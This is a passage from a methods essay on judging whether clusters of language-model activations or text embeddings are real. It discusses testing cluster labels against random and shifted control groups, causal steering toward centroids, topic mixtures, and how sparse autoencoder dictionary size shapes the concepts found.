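These replies show that the conditions can be made compatible, but they don't help an analyst decide whether clusters exist. If centroids serve as the centres, the relative margin is one minus the centroid-based silhouette, so the evenly spread line gets a fairly good score of about 0.29 at K = 2. Ackerman and Ben-David's richness condition also excludes the one-cluster partition, so a score can meet it without being able to identify data that have no clusters. The analyst still needs a comparison with a null model.

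### From a number to a name

Naming clusters can make an arbitrary partition look like a set of categories. For example, an algorithm produces cluster 7, a person or language model reads some of its members and labels it "expressions of doubt", and later analyses use the name instead of the number. The name suggests that the members share something that texts outside the cluster lack, although nobody may have checked those texts.

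People and models can find a theme in almost any group of texts because they have many themes to choose from. Suppose a labeller can think of 100 themes, each of which fits 30% of all texts, independently of the others. A given theme has only about a 5% chance of fitting at least six of ten randomly chosen texts, but the chance that at least one of the 100 themes does so is over 99%. The chosen theme would still fit only about 30% of new texts from the same source, so a label should always be tested on texts the labeller did not see.

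*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) checked its labels on random members of each cluster, which is a harder test than showing only the most typical ones. It clustered words in context by their susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its training data, rather than by activations or embeddings. The researchers judged whether 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters fitted the cluster's theme. More than 90% did in seven clusters, including all those the researchers had picked at random. Only one cluster fell below 75%, and they had chosen it for the variety of its tokens.

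This is good evidence that the labels describe most members of those clusters. The shares are approximate, since 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true share of about 73% to 98%. The exceptions in a cluster labelled as months and seasons included years and the word "date", so a broader label such as "dates and times" might fit better. But a sample of members doesn't show how many words outside the cluster would fit the label equally well, and a claim about the cluster's border depends on those words.

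### Better controls for labels

Showing the labeller texts from outside the group helps. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled each entry of a sparse autoencoder by giving a language model ten random phrases that activate the entry and ten that do not. They described a cluster of documents by looking for concepts that are more common inside it than outside.

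Labels can also be judged by whether they distinguish clusters. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) uses this standard to compare language model labels with more traditional ones in four disciplines. If the labels of two clusters fit both sets of papers equally well, they give no reason to keep the clusters separate.

Random groups are a useful control, but clusters can easily outperform them because nearby vectors usually have related meanings. A stricter control uses shifted groups, which the analyst forms by picking points on the borders between clusters and collecting each point's nearest neighbours into a group of typical cluster size. The analyst then labels these groups in the same way as the clusters.

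If activations lie evenly along a line according to the year a text describes, from 1900 to 2000, k-means with K = 4 divides them into four groups of 25 years each. Labels for these groups would be accurate on new texts, but labels for groups shifted by half a cluster, such as 1912 to 1937, would be equally accurate. This accuracy would show that the activations contain information about dates, but not that there is a break in 1925.

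For a cluster of activations, a reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Write the label from one half of the texts, and allow the answer that the group has no common theme.
2. Ask a judge who doesn't know the clusters whether the label fits texts from the other half. Include members, nearby non-members and random non-members.
3. Repeat both steps for random groups and shifted groups of the same size.

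If a label fits 90% of members, 85% of nearby non-members and 5% of random texts, it describes a region of the space but isn't evidence for the cluster's border. A large drop between members and nearby non-members would be better evidence, provided groups made by shifting the cluster don't show the same drop.

If a cluster's label fails such tests, researchers should refer to the cluster by number, as in the study of gpt-oss-20b's twelve groups, because readers might mistake a name for a finding.

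### Shifting activations towards a centroid

A causal test checks whether the model uses what the label describes. The analyst first writes down what the label predicts. If a cluster represents doubt, for example, moving activations towards it should make the model recheck its work more often. The analyst then moves an activation $x$ part of the way towards the cluster's centroid $\mu_k$,

$$x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k,$$

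with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and compares the model's behaviour with the prediction.

The LACOAT and factor-analyser studies changed activations in related ways. Their results are stronger evidence than a good label, because they show that the direction affects the model's output. But they don't show that the cluster has a boundary.

The evenly spread line makes this clear. Let the position $s$ of an activation on the line represent sentiment, from 0 for very negative to 1 for very positive, and let the model call a text positive with probability

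$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}.$$

K-means with K = 4 produces these clusters:

| Plausible label | Centroid | Probability of "positive" at the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 0.125 | 2% |
| Mildly negative | 0.375 | 22% |
| Mildly positive | 0.625 | 78% |
| Strongly positive | 0.875 | 98% |

Moving an activation to any of the four centroids changes the output as that cluster's label predicts, so all four clusters pass the causal test. A shifted group centred on 0.5 and labelled "neutral" would also pass. The clusters pass because the line is a meaningful direction, and they would pass however the line was divided.

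To look for a boundary in the model's processing, the analyst can move activations in small steps from one centroid to the next. If the model treats the clusters as separate categories, its behaviour should change little within each cluster and quickly near the boundary. The log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, are a better measure of this change than probabilities, which flatten near 0 and 1 even without a boundary. In the example, the log odds rise by the same amount at every step, so the model has no boundaries between the four clusters.

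The analyst should then repeat the test with a different K. The borders that k-means draws will move, but a boundary in the model's processing should stay in the same place. The steps may pass through regions that contain almost no real activations, where the model may behave unusually, so the analyst should also check the result against real texts whose activations lie near the path.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. Moving one activation could have no effect even if the cluster is real, because the model may have stored the same information elsewhere, or a later layer may have already received it from other tokens.

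### Trees, soft membership and axes

If these tests find no boundary, the analyst can use a description that doesn't need one, such as a tree, which keeps several levels of detail at once. Kleinberg's theorem doesn't apply directly to trees, because it concerns methods that return a single partition. But an algorithm such as Ward's method will build a tree even from points with no clusters, so the tree should show how strong the evidence is for each split.

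Soft membership, such as the probabilities from a Gaussian mixture, avoids assigning each point to a single group. But these probabilities can be close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere even if the data are continuous. For example, if two equally common round components have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 6 apart, a point only 1 unit from the midpoint has a 99.8% probability of belonging to the nearer component. The model calculates this probability by assuming that there are two components, so a high value doesn't test that assumption.

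When the variation is gradual, one or more continuous axes may be the simplest description. If points are spread evenly along a line, a single coordinate explains all of the variance. If activations shift along a line as a model becomes more certain, plotting the model's behaviour against that coordinate would also show whether the behaviour changes suddenly.

Choosing axes first also makes the purpose of a clustering explicit. Jiang, Sun and colleagues pass each text through Llama-3.3-70B and record which entries of a sparse autoencoder become active at layer 50. The resulting vectors are embeddings built from the activations of a model that processes the text but need not have generated it. The analyst can keep only the entries related to a property such as tone. Spectral clustering then groups the texts, measuring the similarity of two texts as the number of entries active in both divided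 by the number active in either.

An analyst might cluster four texts: an angry one about trains, an angry one about food, a polite one about trains and a polite one about food. Using only the tone entries gives an angry pair and a polite pair, while using only the subject entries gives a trains pair and a food pair. If the analyst keeps both kinds of entry, each text has a similarity of 1/3 to two others, and the two groupings are equally good. Both distinctions are real, and nothing in the data makes either grouping the true one.

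### Documents that mix topics

Many texts cover several topics, which is another reason why sharp borders may be missing. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, studies what clusters of text embeddings mean in this case. His model treats each document as a mixture of topics, where each topic is a set of probabilities for the words. If topic $t$ supplies a share $\theta_{dt}$ of the words in document $d$, the average of the document's word embeddings is, for a long document, approximately

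$$e_d=\sum_t \theta_{dt}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the average embedding of words drawn from topic $t$. The result applies to word embeddings that match how often words occur together. Freyaldenhoven proves that Word2Vec, a standard method, recovers this arrangement with some distortion. The theory does not cover hidden activations.

With two topics, every document lies on the line between $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the shares vary evenly from 0 to 1, the documents are spread evenly along that line, as in the earlier example, and k-means with K = 4 would divide the two-topic documents into four clusters. A cluster is therefore a set of documents with similar mixtures, and the number of clusters need not equal the number of topics.

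With three topics, the documents lie in a triangle. If they fill it evenly and the corners are equally far apart, k-means with K = 3 can divide them by their largest topic. On average, that topic supplies only 61% of a document's words, and in a quarter of the documents no topic supplies half. Naming each cluster after its main topic would hide most of this mixing.

Clusters can still be real in this model if many documents share nearly the same mixture. Freyaldenhoven proves that when documents are packed tightly enough around a few common mixtures, k-means will stay at the correct partition if it reaches it. But separation between the groups does not guarantee that this partition is the unique optimum, so the analyst still can't assume that k-means will find it.

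He also tests the approach on 363 U.S. metropolitan areas. A language model wrote a 500-word description of each local economy, and k-means grouped embeddings of the descriptions. The groups included areas with Sunbelt growth and areas that depend on energy and other resources. They separated employment patterns more sharply than groups based on industry and demographic data.

That is good evidence that the groups are useful for studying employment, but weaker evidence that they are natural types of city. The language model may have relied on familiar stereotypes when it wrote the descriptions, which would make the cities look more tightly clustered than their economies are. Repeating the analysis with descriptions by local economists would help check this.

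### Dictionary size in large sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid forcing each text or token into one group, since several dictionary entries can be active at once. But the analyst chooses the number of entries, which affects how finely the dictionary divides concepts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues used a dictionary with 65,536 entries, of which 61,521 have labels available. These numbers can't be read as a count of the concepts in Llama-3.3-70B. Jiang, Sun and colleagues note that a concept of interest may be broader than a single entry.

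In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionary entries are basic units by inserting entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction of the activations, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others could replace similar entries already in the smaller dictionary.

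They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first, and found that many entries could be broken down. An entry for Einstein, for instance, was a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A smaller dictionary could represent Einstein by combining several general entries, while a larger one could give him his own entry.

A larger dictionary therefore captures more information, but its entries need not be more basic. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task unless someone finds a better way to identify basic units. A researcher who uses different entries for two concepts as evidence that a model separates them should check whether the concepts also have different entries in dictionaries of other sizes.
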